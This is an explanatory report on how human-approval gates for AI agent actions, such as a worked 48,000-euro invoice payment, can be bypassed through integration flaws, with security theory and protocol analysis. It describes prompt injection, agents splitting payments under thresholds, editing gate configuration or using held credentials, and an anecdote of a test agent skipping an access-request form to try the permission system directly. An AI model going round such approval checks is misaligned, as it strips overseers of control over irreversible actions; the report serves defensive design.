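# Whether Human-Approval Gates on AI Agent Actions Can Be Bypassed Through Integration Flaws

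## What an approval gate is and what it connects to

An approval gate is a check that holds an AI agent's action until an authorised person approves it. Organisations put gates in front of high-impact actions, meaning those that are hard or impossible to undo, such as making a payment, deleting a database or releasing new software to customers. Long before AI, companies asked for a second signature on large cheques for the same reason.

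An approval gate usually involves several pieces of software. It receives a request from the program that runs the agent, shows it to a person, often asks for proof of identity from a phone or security key, and sends the result to the system that carries out the action. Any of these connections can be faulty even when the gate itself is sound. Such a fault is an integration flaw, and if the action then takes effect without a valid approval, the gate has been bypassed.

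An agent is an AI model run in a loop, with tools through which it can act on other systems. The model only produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On each pass, the model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call with a structured message that names the tool and its inputs. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, divides the harness into eight layers, one of which controls when a proposed action may become an external one. Approval gates belong in that layer. Because a model cannot make a payment by itself, there is always a point between the proposal and the payment where a check could be placed.

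Few people would tolerate having to approve every action an agent takes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do, then applies rules in a fixed order, first blocking what is always forbidden, then allowing what is harmless, and finally sending the rest to a person. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), searches and calculations run freely, the agent can send emails and edit files if it notifies the user, and deletions and money transfers wait for approval. The guide also suggests automatic approval for kinds of action that users always approve. That seems a poor rule for payments, since a long run of genuine invoices is weak evidence that the next one is genuine.

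An approval gate must come before the action, unlike some other forms of human oversight. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists approval before execution, alarms that halt the agent on signs of risk, and review after execution as common patterns. Reviewing a payment afterwards may help to recover the money, but it can't prevent the payment.

Commercial products differ a good deal in which actions they hold for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five products in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for explicit approval of every action covered by a permissions policy, and they found no way to turn this off. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they found no way to set browser permissions.

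### One invoice, from proposal to payment

At a hypothetical company, an agent handles supplier bills, and policy requires the finance manager to approve any payment above 10,000 euros. An invoice for 48,000 euros arrives by email.

The model reads the email and the matching purchase order, then proposes a call to the payment tool with an account number, an amount and a reference. Its only input is the text in its context, which includes both the company's instructions and text that outsiders wrote. This exposes it to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent has to process, such as an email, a web page or the invoice itself. The model may then follow the attacker's instructions as if they came from its user. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the model's output as only a proposal, which needs authority from another source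 before anything runs.

The harness receives the proposed call with its exact parameters. It has the company's permission rules but no independent information about whether the company owes this supplier anything, so it relies on its own configuration. In some designs, whether a person is involved depends on a label attached to the tool, such as one marking it as destructive. If somebody has labelled the payment tool wrongly, the request never reaches the gate.

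Here the label is correct, and the gate stores the request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how this can work. The system saves the complete call, including the tool's name and every parameter, sends a request to the designated approver and suspends that chain of actions. The agent can do other work in the meantime. After approval, the system restores the saved call and resumes where it stopped, so the parameters cannot change between the request and the payment. The gate has the exact action and a list of people who may approve it, but it relies on the authenticator to verify that one of them answered.

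The finance manager now sees a screen with a supplier, an account number and an amount. The manager may have information that no component has, such as whether the goods arrived, but knows only what the screen shows about the pending payment, and that text may come from an untrustworthy source. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Verifiable Action Card* that browser agents describe the pending action in words the model wrote or the software copied from the page, and an attacker can influence both.

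The manager approves the invoice by touching a fingerprint reader on a phone. The phone is the authenticator, the device or service that proves who the approver is. It holds a secret key and can confirm that a registered fingerprint unlocked that key. In an ordinary sign-in, the phone has no information about the invoice.

The next component, the executor, holds the credential for the company's bank account and makes the payment. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes an executor that grants access to a dashboard. It takes the approved details from the approval record rather than from the agent, and checks again that the approver still has the authority to approve. The agent never receives the credential. An executor for the invoice could work the same way. Its weak point is the approval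 record. If other components can write to that record, or if the executor also accepts calls without one, the earlier checks can be bypassed.

The bank, at the end of the chain, receives an instruction under the company's credential. It may run its own fraud checks, but it has no information about the agent, the gate or the finance manager unless the company passes the evidence along. OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST, the US standards agency, that when an agent uses a person's login, its actions look exactly like the person's in every audit log, so an investigator cannot tell which of them acted. The foundation's members report insurers whose agents make claim decisions while signed in as human adjusters.

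### Who approved, and what they approved

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires users to prove their identity with at least two different kinds of factor, so two passwords are not enough. Futurae, a company that sells authentication software, lists three kinds: something the user knows, such as a PIN; something the user has, such as a phone; and something the user is, such as a fingerprint.

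The finance manager may have passed such a check at nine in the morning, six hours before the invoice comes up for approval. Step-up authentication requires a fresh or stronger check at the moment of the sensitive action, so the gate does not rely on the session opened that morning. Out-of-band approval means that the manager answers over a channel the agent does not control. An agent working in the manager's own browser can probably reach an "approve" button there, and Vuppala points out in Biometric Update that the record of approval is worthless if the agent can press the button itself. The agent cannot tap a button on a separate phone unless it has access to that phone.

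All of this establishes who approved a payment, but not what payment they thought they were approving. The manager's fingerprint is equally genuine whether the payment is for 48,000 euros or 480,000. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest in the issue, described the same gap at the Authenticate 2026 conference. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the company worries about agents that can show a valid passkey (a cryptographic key used in place of a password) when nobody has verified the specific intent.

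Banks have dealt with this problem for years. EU law requires "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must be told the amount and the payee, and the system must generate an authentication code specific to both. The payment provider must then check that the code it accepts matches the original amount and payee. Twilio's *Understanding Dynamic Linking in PSD2* adds that each code works only once. Barclaycard explains that without the link, a fraudster who intercepts a £100 payment could turn it into a £1,000 payment to somebody else.

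The required link can be difficult to build. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), some hardware tokens have digit-only keypads, so they cannot compute a code over a full IBAN, the international account number, which contains letters. Their codes can be specific to the payee only as far as the digits identify the payee. The rule is addressed to payment service providers, so a company that puts its own gate in front of a payment tool or a command that deletes data has to build the link between person and action itself.

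### Bypass, bad decision, missing gate

Suppose the 48,000 euros ends up with a fraudster. That alone does not mean that anything bypassed the gate.

If the finance manager saw the correct account and amount but approved the payment because they believed a fake invoice, the gate worked and the approver made a bad decision. Badly designed gates make such decisions more likely. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and its coding agent can instead ask for approval of a whole plan at the start. Repairing the link between the gate and the executor won't reduce this inattention, which requires fewer or clearer requests.

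The company may also have set no gate where it needed one. Suppose a forged email led the agent to change the supplier's account number in the company's records a week earlier, and policy let it edit those records without approval. The payment request now matches the records, so the manager approves it in good faith, and no required check has been skipped. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with this kind of case, where an action that is acceptable in isolation completes something the user had forbidden. It proposes showing the approver the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones. A simpler remedy is to require approval for changes to account numbers as well.

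A bypass occurs when the payment goes out without a valid approval of that payment. The classification is less clear when the manager says yes to a screen showing the supplier's account, but the stored call contains a different account. It makes more sense to count this as a bypass than as a deceived approver's bad decision, because the manager never approved the payment that went out.

The repair is also technical. Irshad and colleagues built a browser that reads the recipient and the amount from the form the agent is about to submit, displays them in a part of the window that the web page cannot draw on, and compares them with the form again just before sending it. In a benchmark of 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time without this protection, depending on the model, and never with it. Legitimate tasks went through 78% of the time. In these tests, a program stood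 in for the human approver, and the attacker could not tamper with the executor or the browser's own frame. The tests therefore provide good evidence about display and binding but little about the rest of a gate.

### Six properties of a gate

The faults that count as a bypass of the invoice gate correspond to six properties that the gate could lack.

| Property | Meaning | Without it, for the invoice |
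|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every path to the action passes through the gate. | The agent pays through a second tool, and the manager never gets a request. |
| Binding | An approval is valid only for the exact action and parameters approved. | The manager approves 48,000 euros for the supplier, and the executor sends a different sum or uses a different account. |
| Authenticity | The approval provably came from an authorised person. | The executor acts on an "approved" message that the agent wrote. |
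| Single use | An approval works once and expires. | One approval pays the invoice twice. |
| Fail closed | The gate refuses the action when any part of the check is missing, broken or late. | The approval service crashes and the money leaves anyway. |
| Faithful display | What the approver sees is what the executor will carry out. | The screen shows the supplier's account, and the money goes to another. |

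Approval gates can fail without any attacker. Vuppala's team was testing an assistant built only to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form within seconds and tried the permission system directly. It was trying to be helpful, but its attempt tested whether the gate covered that route. Gaps in coverage can also be easy to overlook in a product's design. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that commands can reach, applies only to Codex's own command-line tool. Tools that a customer connects from outside have to enforce their own limits, so a company that adds a payment tool can't assume that the harness's protections extend to it.

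An approval must remain single-use even when the network fails. If the bank's confirmation is lost, the executor may retry, and without a record that the approval has been used, the supplier is paid twice, for a total of 96,000 euros. A retry must also be able to find the first payment through that record, or even an executor working as intended cannot determine whether the bill has been paid.

Michael and Roesner count failing closed among the established principles of permission systems, but published designs apply it less strictly than one would expect, particularly when nobody answers an approval request. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) either ends the action or keeps it on hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also permits the agent to "proceed with safe default", which for a payment means not sending it, but leaves the integrator to decide what is safe.

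The next section uses theory to examine whether these six properties are enough. Later sections cover other evidence from protocol specifications, vulnerability records, experiments, studies of approvers, and tests a company can run on its own gate.

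## Theory of a gate that cannot be skipped

Most of the theory behind approval gates dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when many people shared one computer. The US Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same machine, and worried that somebody with a legitimate account would write a program to reach files they had no right to see. Controlling who could log in would not stop such a person. An AI agent is in a similar position because it has real permissions inside a company's systems and may follow an outsider's instructions.

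*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required the mechanism that does the checking to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. If a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny. At the company with the 48,000-euro invoice, that would apply to an emergency override for administrators and to any rule that approves small payments automatically.

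Anderson's example of failure was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that protection switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

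Coverage, one of the six properties of a gate, is Anderson's "always invoked" requirement applied to a single action. The list should also include tamper-proofness. If the agent can edit the configuration file that sets the 10,000-euro threshold, it can raise the threshold until no payment needs approval, even though every payment still passes through the gate and nobody forges or reuses an approval.

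The reference monitor also depends on the system having identified every user and having secure connections to them. In an approval gate, those are the connections to the authenticator and the approver's screen, so Anderson's requirements don't cover authenticity or faithful display, which need other safeguards.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), used the word "prescript" for something close to an approval gate. A prescript is a rule that people must follow before they get access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". Their principle of complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. The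 same concern applies to an approval, which is also a remembered result.

Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block somebody, who soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed for years because it lets something through. A gate is therefore safer if it holds every tool call except those listed as harmless, rather than only calls to tools that somebody remembered to label as dangerous.

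Recent monitors for agents are designed to meet the same requirements, and whether they achieve complete mediation depends on where they are placed. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, which runs in its own process as the only proxy between the model and its tool server. Every tool call passes through ARM because the assumed deployment has no other path to the tools. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor lower, where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, because a monitor of tool calls can check only the actions that an agent declares. An agent with a general-purpose terminal might declare only that it is running a script, even if the script makes a payment. The lower position solves this problem as long as data has no other way in or out. Even there, *Kairos* notes, a monitor can only approximate where an instruction came from, so one that can only allow or block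 actions must err by blocking legitimate work or allowing attacks.

### The confused deputy

A system can check every request and still allow one it should refuse if it checks the wrong party's authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it collected usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the company lost its billing information.

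The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and it had no way to indicate which one it meant to use for each file. Hardy found problems with the obvious repairs. A list of forbidden file names would need a change for every new sensitive file. A command for switching between the two authorities worked until some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a customer without a ticket for the billing file could not name it as the output.

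The executor in the invoice example could become a confused deputy too, because it holds the bank credential and acts on the agent's payment requests. If it checks that an approval exists but reads the account number from the agent's request, the manager's approval of the supplier's invoice could be used to pay somebody else. An executor that, like Vuppala's, takes the payment details from the approval record avoids this by treating the approval much like a capability.

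*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) sets two requirements for an approval, which amount to authenticity and binding. An approval that names only a tool or a session lacks binding and may authorise arguments that nobody reviewed. This matters because approvals are common. In a survey by Wang and colleagues, 15 of 21 production agent systems rely on some form of approval at run time.

### What can change after approval

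The gap between time of check and time of use is another old problem. In *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues trace it to McPhee, who described in 1974 how somebody can deliberately change what a system checked after the validity check but before the operation that depends on it.

In 2004, Dean and Hu tried repeating the check for file access, so that an attacker would have to win the same race many times in a row. A year later, Borisov and colleagues showed that an attacker could slow the program down and win almost every time. Tsafrir and colleagues argue that programmers need a function that performs the check and the use as a kind of transaction, with no usable opening between them.

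A human approval can't work quite like that, because the finance manager may take hours to answer. The gate can freeze some things in the meantime, such as the stored call with its parameters. The executor has to recheck the rest just before it pays. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a system called EffectMatch ties each approval to the state of the task as well as to the payment. If a manager approves invoice 4711 and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment.

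*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers devoted to this gap in agents. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (2025), tested several remedies on 66 tasks. One remedy merges the checking tool and the acting tool into a single tool. According to the review, the combined remedies reduced the rate of such flaws in the agents' runs from 12% to 8%. Two thirds of the flaws therefore remained, which is far too many for a system that sends payments.

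### The command-gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, turn the reference monitor into a theorem about agents. Their Command Gate accepts only actions from a finite list instead of free-form tool calls. They define it by a tuple F = (A, T, P, σ), where A is the set of action types, T a type system for the parameters, P a set of policy rules, and σ the function that decides:

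σ: A × T × Context → {allow, deny}

The model proposes an action σ from the set A. A checker that contains no language model evaluates σ, using context such as the user's identity and the session. If the result is "allow", a trusted adapter translates σ into a real tool call.

The theorem assumes that σ is implemented correctly, is deterministic, contains no language model, and checks every action before it executes (complete mediation). Under these assumptions, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action to execute if it is outside A or σ denies it.

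Bhattarai and Vu give no proof, but a short one is possible. Under complete mediation, every action passes through σ before it runs. The model takes no part in computing σ, so persuasive text cannot turn a denial into permission. A denied action therefore never runs. This argument depends almost entirely on its premises. Complete mediation is the same as coverage, so a company that assumes complete mediation is assuming most of what it wanted to find out about its gate.

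The model cannot change σ, but it chooses some of the inputs. With a threshold of 10,000 euros, a manipulated agent could propose five payments of 9,600 euros instead of one for 48,000. If the policy looks at each payment separately, σ allows all five and the theorem still holds. *Bounded Agents* (2026) has a broader test that would help here. It includes a cumulative budget and a ban on certain combinations with earlier actions, as well as a single-use approval token for the exact action, parameters and session.

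Human approval has to reach σ through the context, as evidence that somebody confirmed the action. If the agent can write that evidence itself, σ will correctly allow a payment that nobody approved. A translation error in the adapter could also send a different amount from the one σ allowed. Bhattarai and Vu list the adapters among the components that the system must trust, along with the parser, policy engine, log and the component that labels information. They also separate authorisation from overall safety, because an agent can do harm through permitted actions.

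*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that delegation, where one agent passes a task to another, cannot bypass human approval. Its algorithm computes one flag for the whole chain of calls, which is 1 if any step requires approval. If the flag is 1, the algorithm requires approval unless evidence of it is present. The proof does not cover what makes that evidence genuine or whether every delegation in a real system goes through the algorithm.

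*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) proves more from fewer assumptions. Agenra is a policy language whose checking core runs in Lean, a programming language that can also verify proofs. Each approval covers one exact call, and the core uses it up before the tool runs, so a retry after a failure needs a new approval. The guarantee still depends on Python code that translates policies and passes calls along, on tools doing only what their declarations state, and on the application's procedure for issuing approvals.

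The policy itself can also be wrong, and a verified core will still enforce it. In one test, Shivakumar and colleagues raised the limit on how often an agent could send a report. The change broke no legitimate workflow, but it permitted a second approved send when the task allowed only one.

### Guarded commits, step by step

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for human approval that addresses a weakness of ordinary logs. An entry such as "Alice approved" does not identify what Alice approved, under which policy, or for which sequence of steps. In this design, the executor must check a much fuller record before it commits (carries out the irreversible action). The paper's running example is a code change that an agent proposes and a person reviews, but the design also fits the invoice.

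A component called the transaction manager opens a transaction for the payment and pins the current version of the company's approval policy, which then applies until the transaction ends. If the company raises its threshold to 50,000 euros while the invoice is waiting, the old threshold of 10,000 still applies to this payment. The transaction manager also marks the current end of the approval ledger, a list of decisions. The system can add records to this list, but nobody can change the old ones.

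Next, a validator checks the plan, which is a diagram of steps with no loops. For the invoice, the steps might be to retrieve the bill, compare it with the purchase order, get approval and pay. Every route to the payment must specify the kind of approval it requires. Large payments might need the finance manager's approval, while the policy lets an automated rule decide on small ones.

The finance manager then sees a snapshot of the evidence that the policy requires. After the decision, the system adds a ledger record containing the snapshot, the manager's identity and credentials, the policy version and a hash of the payment instruction. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. The manager can correct the instruction before approving it, for example by changing the amount to 45,000 euros because of a credit note. The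 record then contains hashes of the original instruction, the correction and the resulting instruction, and the executor accepts only the resulting instruction.

The software that runs the workflow records the steps actually taken in a list called a witness. The language model never supplies this list, so it cannot falsely list the approval step as taken. The executor tests four conditions just before payment.

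| Condition at commit | The instruction is unchanged at 48,000 euros | The amount has changed to 84,000 euros since approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** the steps taken match a valid route in the plan and include the approval required on that route. | Holds. The route includes the finance manager's approval. | Holds. The workflow took the same route. |
| **Pinning:** the decision belongs to the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start. | Holds. | Holds. |
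| **Artifact identity:** the hash of the instruction matches the hash in the approval record. | Holds. | Fails. The two hashes differ. |
| **Safe reuse or automation:** any reused or automated decision meets extra tests. | Nothing to test, because the manager made a fresh decision. | Nothing to test. |
| **Result** | The executor sends the payment. | The executor blocks the payment, and the system can ask the manager again. |

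In the blocked case, the manager's approval is genuine and the workflow did visit the approval step, so an ordinary log would show an approved invoice. Only comparing the hashes reveals that the approval was for a different payment.

If the bank's system fails during a payment, the executor retries with a key derived from the approval record, so the receiving system can recognise a repeat. Bindschaedler and colleagues still do not promise that the supplier gets paid exactly once, because that depends on how the executor and the external system handle such keys.

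Pinning seems to have a drawback for payments. If the company blocks the supplier an hour after approval and the amount stays the same, the payment could still go ahead, because none of the four conditions compares the supplier's current status with the status in the manager's snapshot. EffectMatch is stricter on this point. A company that adopted guarded commits could also have the executor recheck the supplier's status.

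The design also assumes that the transaction manager, the validator, the executor and the service that writes to the ledger can be trusted. An attacker who controls any of them can defeat the guarantee. The review screen needs as much trust, because if it showed 48,000 euros when the instruction was for 84,000, the resulting record would still pass all four conditions. Bindschaedler and colleagues require the screen to display the logged evidence, but they do not include it among the trusted components.

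### How Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design

In one test, Bindschaedler and colleagues ran the validator on 999 artificial plans with 333 different branching structures. They injected a fault into some of the plans: a missing approval step, an approval of the wrong kind, or an approval that covered only some of the routes. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one, which suggests that its algorithm for finding gaps in a plan works. The test shows little about resistance to attack, as they acknowledge, because they created the faults themselves and did not test the executor's security or its control of the credential.

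They also replayed 271,035 public records of past reviews, covering 33,056 code changes by agents, 236,532 machine-translated passages and 1,447 writing suggestions. Where the data included the reviewed item, the replay reproduced its hash in all 252,386 cases, so an organisation could evidently reconstruct which item a decision applied to. But none of the records contained proof of a reviewer's credentials, so they could not test whether the approvals came from authorised people.

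Bindschaedler and colleagues did find a bad exemption in the replay. They tried a rule that skipped human review for short translations from low-risk sources if they passed some automatic checks. In roughly 63% of the extra cases that skipped review, the rule's decision differed from the one a person had recorded. With the ledger, the researchers could trace the disagreements to that rule. If a company had a similar rule for invoices, a payment could satisfy all four conditions even though the finance manager would have refused it.

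Bindschaedler and colleagues found no existing agent product or workflow engine that combined all four conditions without extra configuration. But they did not compare their design with an approval system in use, and they describe their results as evidence of "feasibility rather than deployment superiority". Nobody yet knows whether guarded commits would prevent more bypasses than a carefully configured conventional system.

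### Why the credential decides the matter

An agent that holds the bank credential can bypass approval by contacting the bank directly, because only the executor checks the four conditions. The whole design therefore requires credential confinement, meaning that only the executor holds the credential.

The problem was less pressing before agents because the person who approved a code change usually also had the login needed to make it. With an agent, the reviewer may approve a change on one screen while the agent's own process has the credential to make it. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and networks, but typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials.

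They suggest three ways to confine a credential, and a company can combine them. The transaction manager can issue a short-lived token for one transaction, step and item, and give it only to the executor. Network rules can prevent the agent from reaching the bank except through a proxy that checks the approval record. Or the operating system can isolate the agent's tools from the credential and leave them a single channel for requesting the payment.

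Every credential that can produce the same effect needs to be confined in the same way. Otherwise, the agent could bypass the gate with an old key from a configuration file, or with a second account that can make payments or create new keys. Confinement also achieves little if the executor pays without a valid record, because the agent then doesn't need to steal the credential.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) recommends recording how enforceable each approval was. Its strongest class is for gates that can pause an action before it has any effect, and another is for systems that only receive evidence afterwards. A company whose agent holds the bank credential has no good reason to put its approvals in the strongest class, however careful the approvers are.

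No theorem can establish that a particular company has confined its credentials, because that depends on the company's keys, network rules and software, and it can stop being true when somebody connects a new tool. Anderson already asked for two separate demonstrations, one that the model of a system is secure and another that the system as built matches the model. The proofs for agent gates mostly provide the first. Agenra partly provides the second by running the same code that was verified, but its users must still trust the surrounding software.

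Attacking the finished system without success does not close this gap either, because, as Anderson observed, a system's security is unknown when a team of hired attackers fails to break in. The premises at least give an engineer specific things to check, such as which processes can read a credential with payment rights and which accounts can write to the approval ledger.

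## What approval protocols guarantee and what they leave to the integrator

A company seldom writes its whole approval gate itself. Its identity provider, the service that signs employees in, can already send a notice to the finance manager's phone, and published protocols define the messages. These protocols specify what every conforming product must do and what is optional. The company has to add whatever they omit, and an omission that nobody notices can easily become an integration flaw.

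Most of the protocols extend OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. The program instead presents an access token, which is data that proves it has permission. An ordinary token lists scopes, which are broad permissions such as "make payments". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes OAuth and many of its extensions as numbered documents called RFCs.

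### An approval over CIBA, message by message

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a program request approval on a separate device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who uses a phone to authorise a payment at a shop's terminal. CIBA comes from the OpenID Foundation and has no RFC number, although some websites give it one.

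For the 48,000-euro invoice, the gate should be the program that requests approval, which CIBA calls the client. If the agent were the client, it would receive the access token after approval and might be able to pay without the executor.

The gate first sends a request directly to the identity provider. It must prove its identity and give exactly one hint about whom to contact, such as the manager's email address. It can add a short message for the manager, a preferred type of login and an expiry time. It can also sign the whole request so that the provider can detect any alteration.

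The provider replies immediately with an unguessable request identifier and the number of seconds until it expires. The specification's example is 120 seconds, which suits a shopper at a till but not a manager who may take hours to answer. The gate can request a longer period, but the provider does not have to grant it. Once the identifier expires, the gate must send a new request.

Next, a notice appears on the manager's phone. The provider chooses the channel and the login method, but it must authenticate the manager and obtain a decision. An attacker might trigger repeated notices, hoping the manager eventually approves one out of annoyance. CIBA has an optional defence, a secret "user code" that the user supplies each time a request starts. That works when the user is at the terminal. Here the agent started the process and the manager is elsewhere, so the gate needs another defence, such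 as a limit on the number of requests.

If the manager declines, the gate receives an error. If the manager approves, the provider issues an access token and an ID token, which is a signed statement of who authenticated. The gate can check repeatedly until the tokens are ready, wait for a notification and then collect them, or have the provider deliver them directly. With direct delivery, the gate must check that the ID token contains the right request identifier and a hash of the access token. A gate that skips this check could accept tokens that belong to another request.

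Finally, the executor uses the access token to make the payment, and CIBA has no rules for this step. The access token may be reusable, even though the request identifier works only once. In the specification's example, the token is valid for two minutes, which is long enough for an executor that keeps no record of used approvals to pay the invoice several times. The provider may also issue a refresh token, which a gate for single payments does not need and which can be used to get new access tokens long after the manager's decision.

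### Why the binding message does not bind the payment

CIBA calls the short message to the manager a "binding message". It links two screens by showing the same code, W4SCT in the specification's example, on the shop's terminal and the shopper's phone, so the shopper can see that the notice belongs to this purchase. When an agent makes the payment, there may be no terminal screen to compare with the phone.

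An integrator could use the message to display "48,000 euros, invoice 4711" and the supplier's name. That would help the manager, but CIBA does not require the tokens to contain the message or the executor to compare it with anything. If the instruction changes to 84,000 euros after the manager approves, the executor still receives a valid token. If the gate copied the text from the agent's description of the payment, the manager may have read a false amount. In both cases, every protocol message can conform to the specification.

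Making the message mandatory does not solve this. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity network, requires a readable statement of purpose in this field when a business requests identity data. That ensures the user receives some text, but it still has no technical link to what happens afterwards.

### Amount and payee as data

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field that is more precise than scopes and can describe a payment by its amount, currency, payee and account number. The field also works in CIBA requests. For the invoice, the gate would fill in the field from the stored call, and the provider would use the same data to ask the manager for consent.

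The provider must reject a request with an unknown field or a missing required one, so a misspelled field name can't cause the amount to be dropped unnoticed. After approval, it must make the granted details available to the service that receives the token, for example by including them in the signed token. The executor can then compare them with the payment instruction and refuse to send 84,000 euros, much as the executor in a guarded commit compares hashes.

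CIBA requires providers to ignore any request field they don't recognise. A provider that does not support RFC 9396 could therefore drop the amount and payee from a request and return an ordinary token without giving the gate an error. The executor has to refuse any token that lacks the amount and payee.

The integrator must decide how to compare two sets of details. Lodderstedt and colleagues define no standard method, because the meaning of a field depends on the type of action. In some systems, for example, permission to write includes permission to read. For a payment, the executor should probably insist that the amount, currency and account are identical. The executor should use the details that the manager granted, which can differ from those the gate requested because the provider may have added a choice that the manager made during approval, such as which company account to debit.

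A careless description can also grant more access than anyone intended, because an entry that lists several actions and several locations permits every combination of them. If an agent needs to read a production database and delete a test database, the request needs two entries. A single entry listing both actions and both databases would also let the agent delete the production database.

RFC 9396 does not make a token single-use, and the token in its payment example lasts an hour. It also leaves developers to agree on how to describe each type of action. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for programs to look up these descriptions and a standard error for requests that contain too little detail.

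### What a fresh login adds

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) gives a service a standard way to reject a token when the login behind it is too old or too weak. Suppose a finance manager logged in six hours before approving an invoice. The payment service can return an error that specifies the strength of login it requires, the maximum age of the login in seconds, or both. The client then sends the manager to sign in again, obtains a new token and repeats the request.

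The new token records when and how the manager signed in. Renewing it does not change the recorded sign-in time, so a program cannot make an old login look recent. This is useful for agents, which may keep renewing the same token for days.

None of this identifies the payment. In one example from Bertocci and Campbell's specification, the new token has only the scope "purchase", which would fit a payment of any size. The specification also lets each service decide when it needs a fresh login. That login normally takes place in a browser, so it is a weak safeguard if the agent controls the browser.

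A company can combine the three specifications, using CIBA to reach the manager on a separate phone, RFC 9396 to describe the payment, and the login time in the token to let the executor reject an old login. The company still has to compare the payment details itself, record which approvals have been used, and get some assurance that the agent has no other route to the bank.

### Payment law and the NIST requirements

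The EU's dynamic-linking rule is stricter about payments than any of these protocols. As Gervais points out in *What proof of human presence must mean*, changing the amount or the payee invalidates the authentication code under that rule. A token under RFC 9396 can also carry the amount and payee, but it stops a payment with a changed amount only if the payment service compares the payment with the token, which the EU rule requires.

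The law also protects only the amount and the payee, so changing the invoice number would not invalidate the code. It doesn't cover an agent deleting a database. For actions in general, Gervais recommends building the approval screen from the same structured description that the executor enforces. The agent can explain its recommendation, but if it changes the destination after approval, the manager has to decide again.

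NIST's login guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, define an out-of-band authenticator as a device that the user controls and that has its own channel to the system checking the login. The user must carry a short-lived secret between that channel and the one used to log in, for example by typing a code from a computer screen into a phone. NIST no longer accepts having the user compare two codes and tap "approve", because people may tap without comparing them. CIBA's binding message relies on this kind of comparison. A company that follows NIST should therefore have its provider authenticate the manager by other means, such as a passkey, before requesting the decision.

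The guidelines also don't accept a biometric match alone as evidence that someone intends to sign in. According to Gervais, a phone's front camera can capture a face during ordinary use, so NIST requires a deliberate act such as tapping a button. The tap shows that the manager meant to sign in, but it doesn't show that the manager agreed to the payment.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve any action the organisation designates. A careless or dishonest finance manager could not then release the 48,000 euros alone. The integrator has to ensure that the approvals come from two different people and apply to the same instruction. Otherwise one person might approve 48,000 euros and the other 84,000, and a system that only counts approvals would send the payment.

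### Support in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools through programs called MCP servers. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the 28 July version, makes support for authorisation optional. A server that supports it must accept only tokens meant for that server and must not pass on any others. This reduces the risk that the server becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

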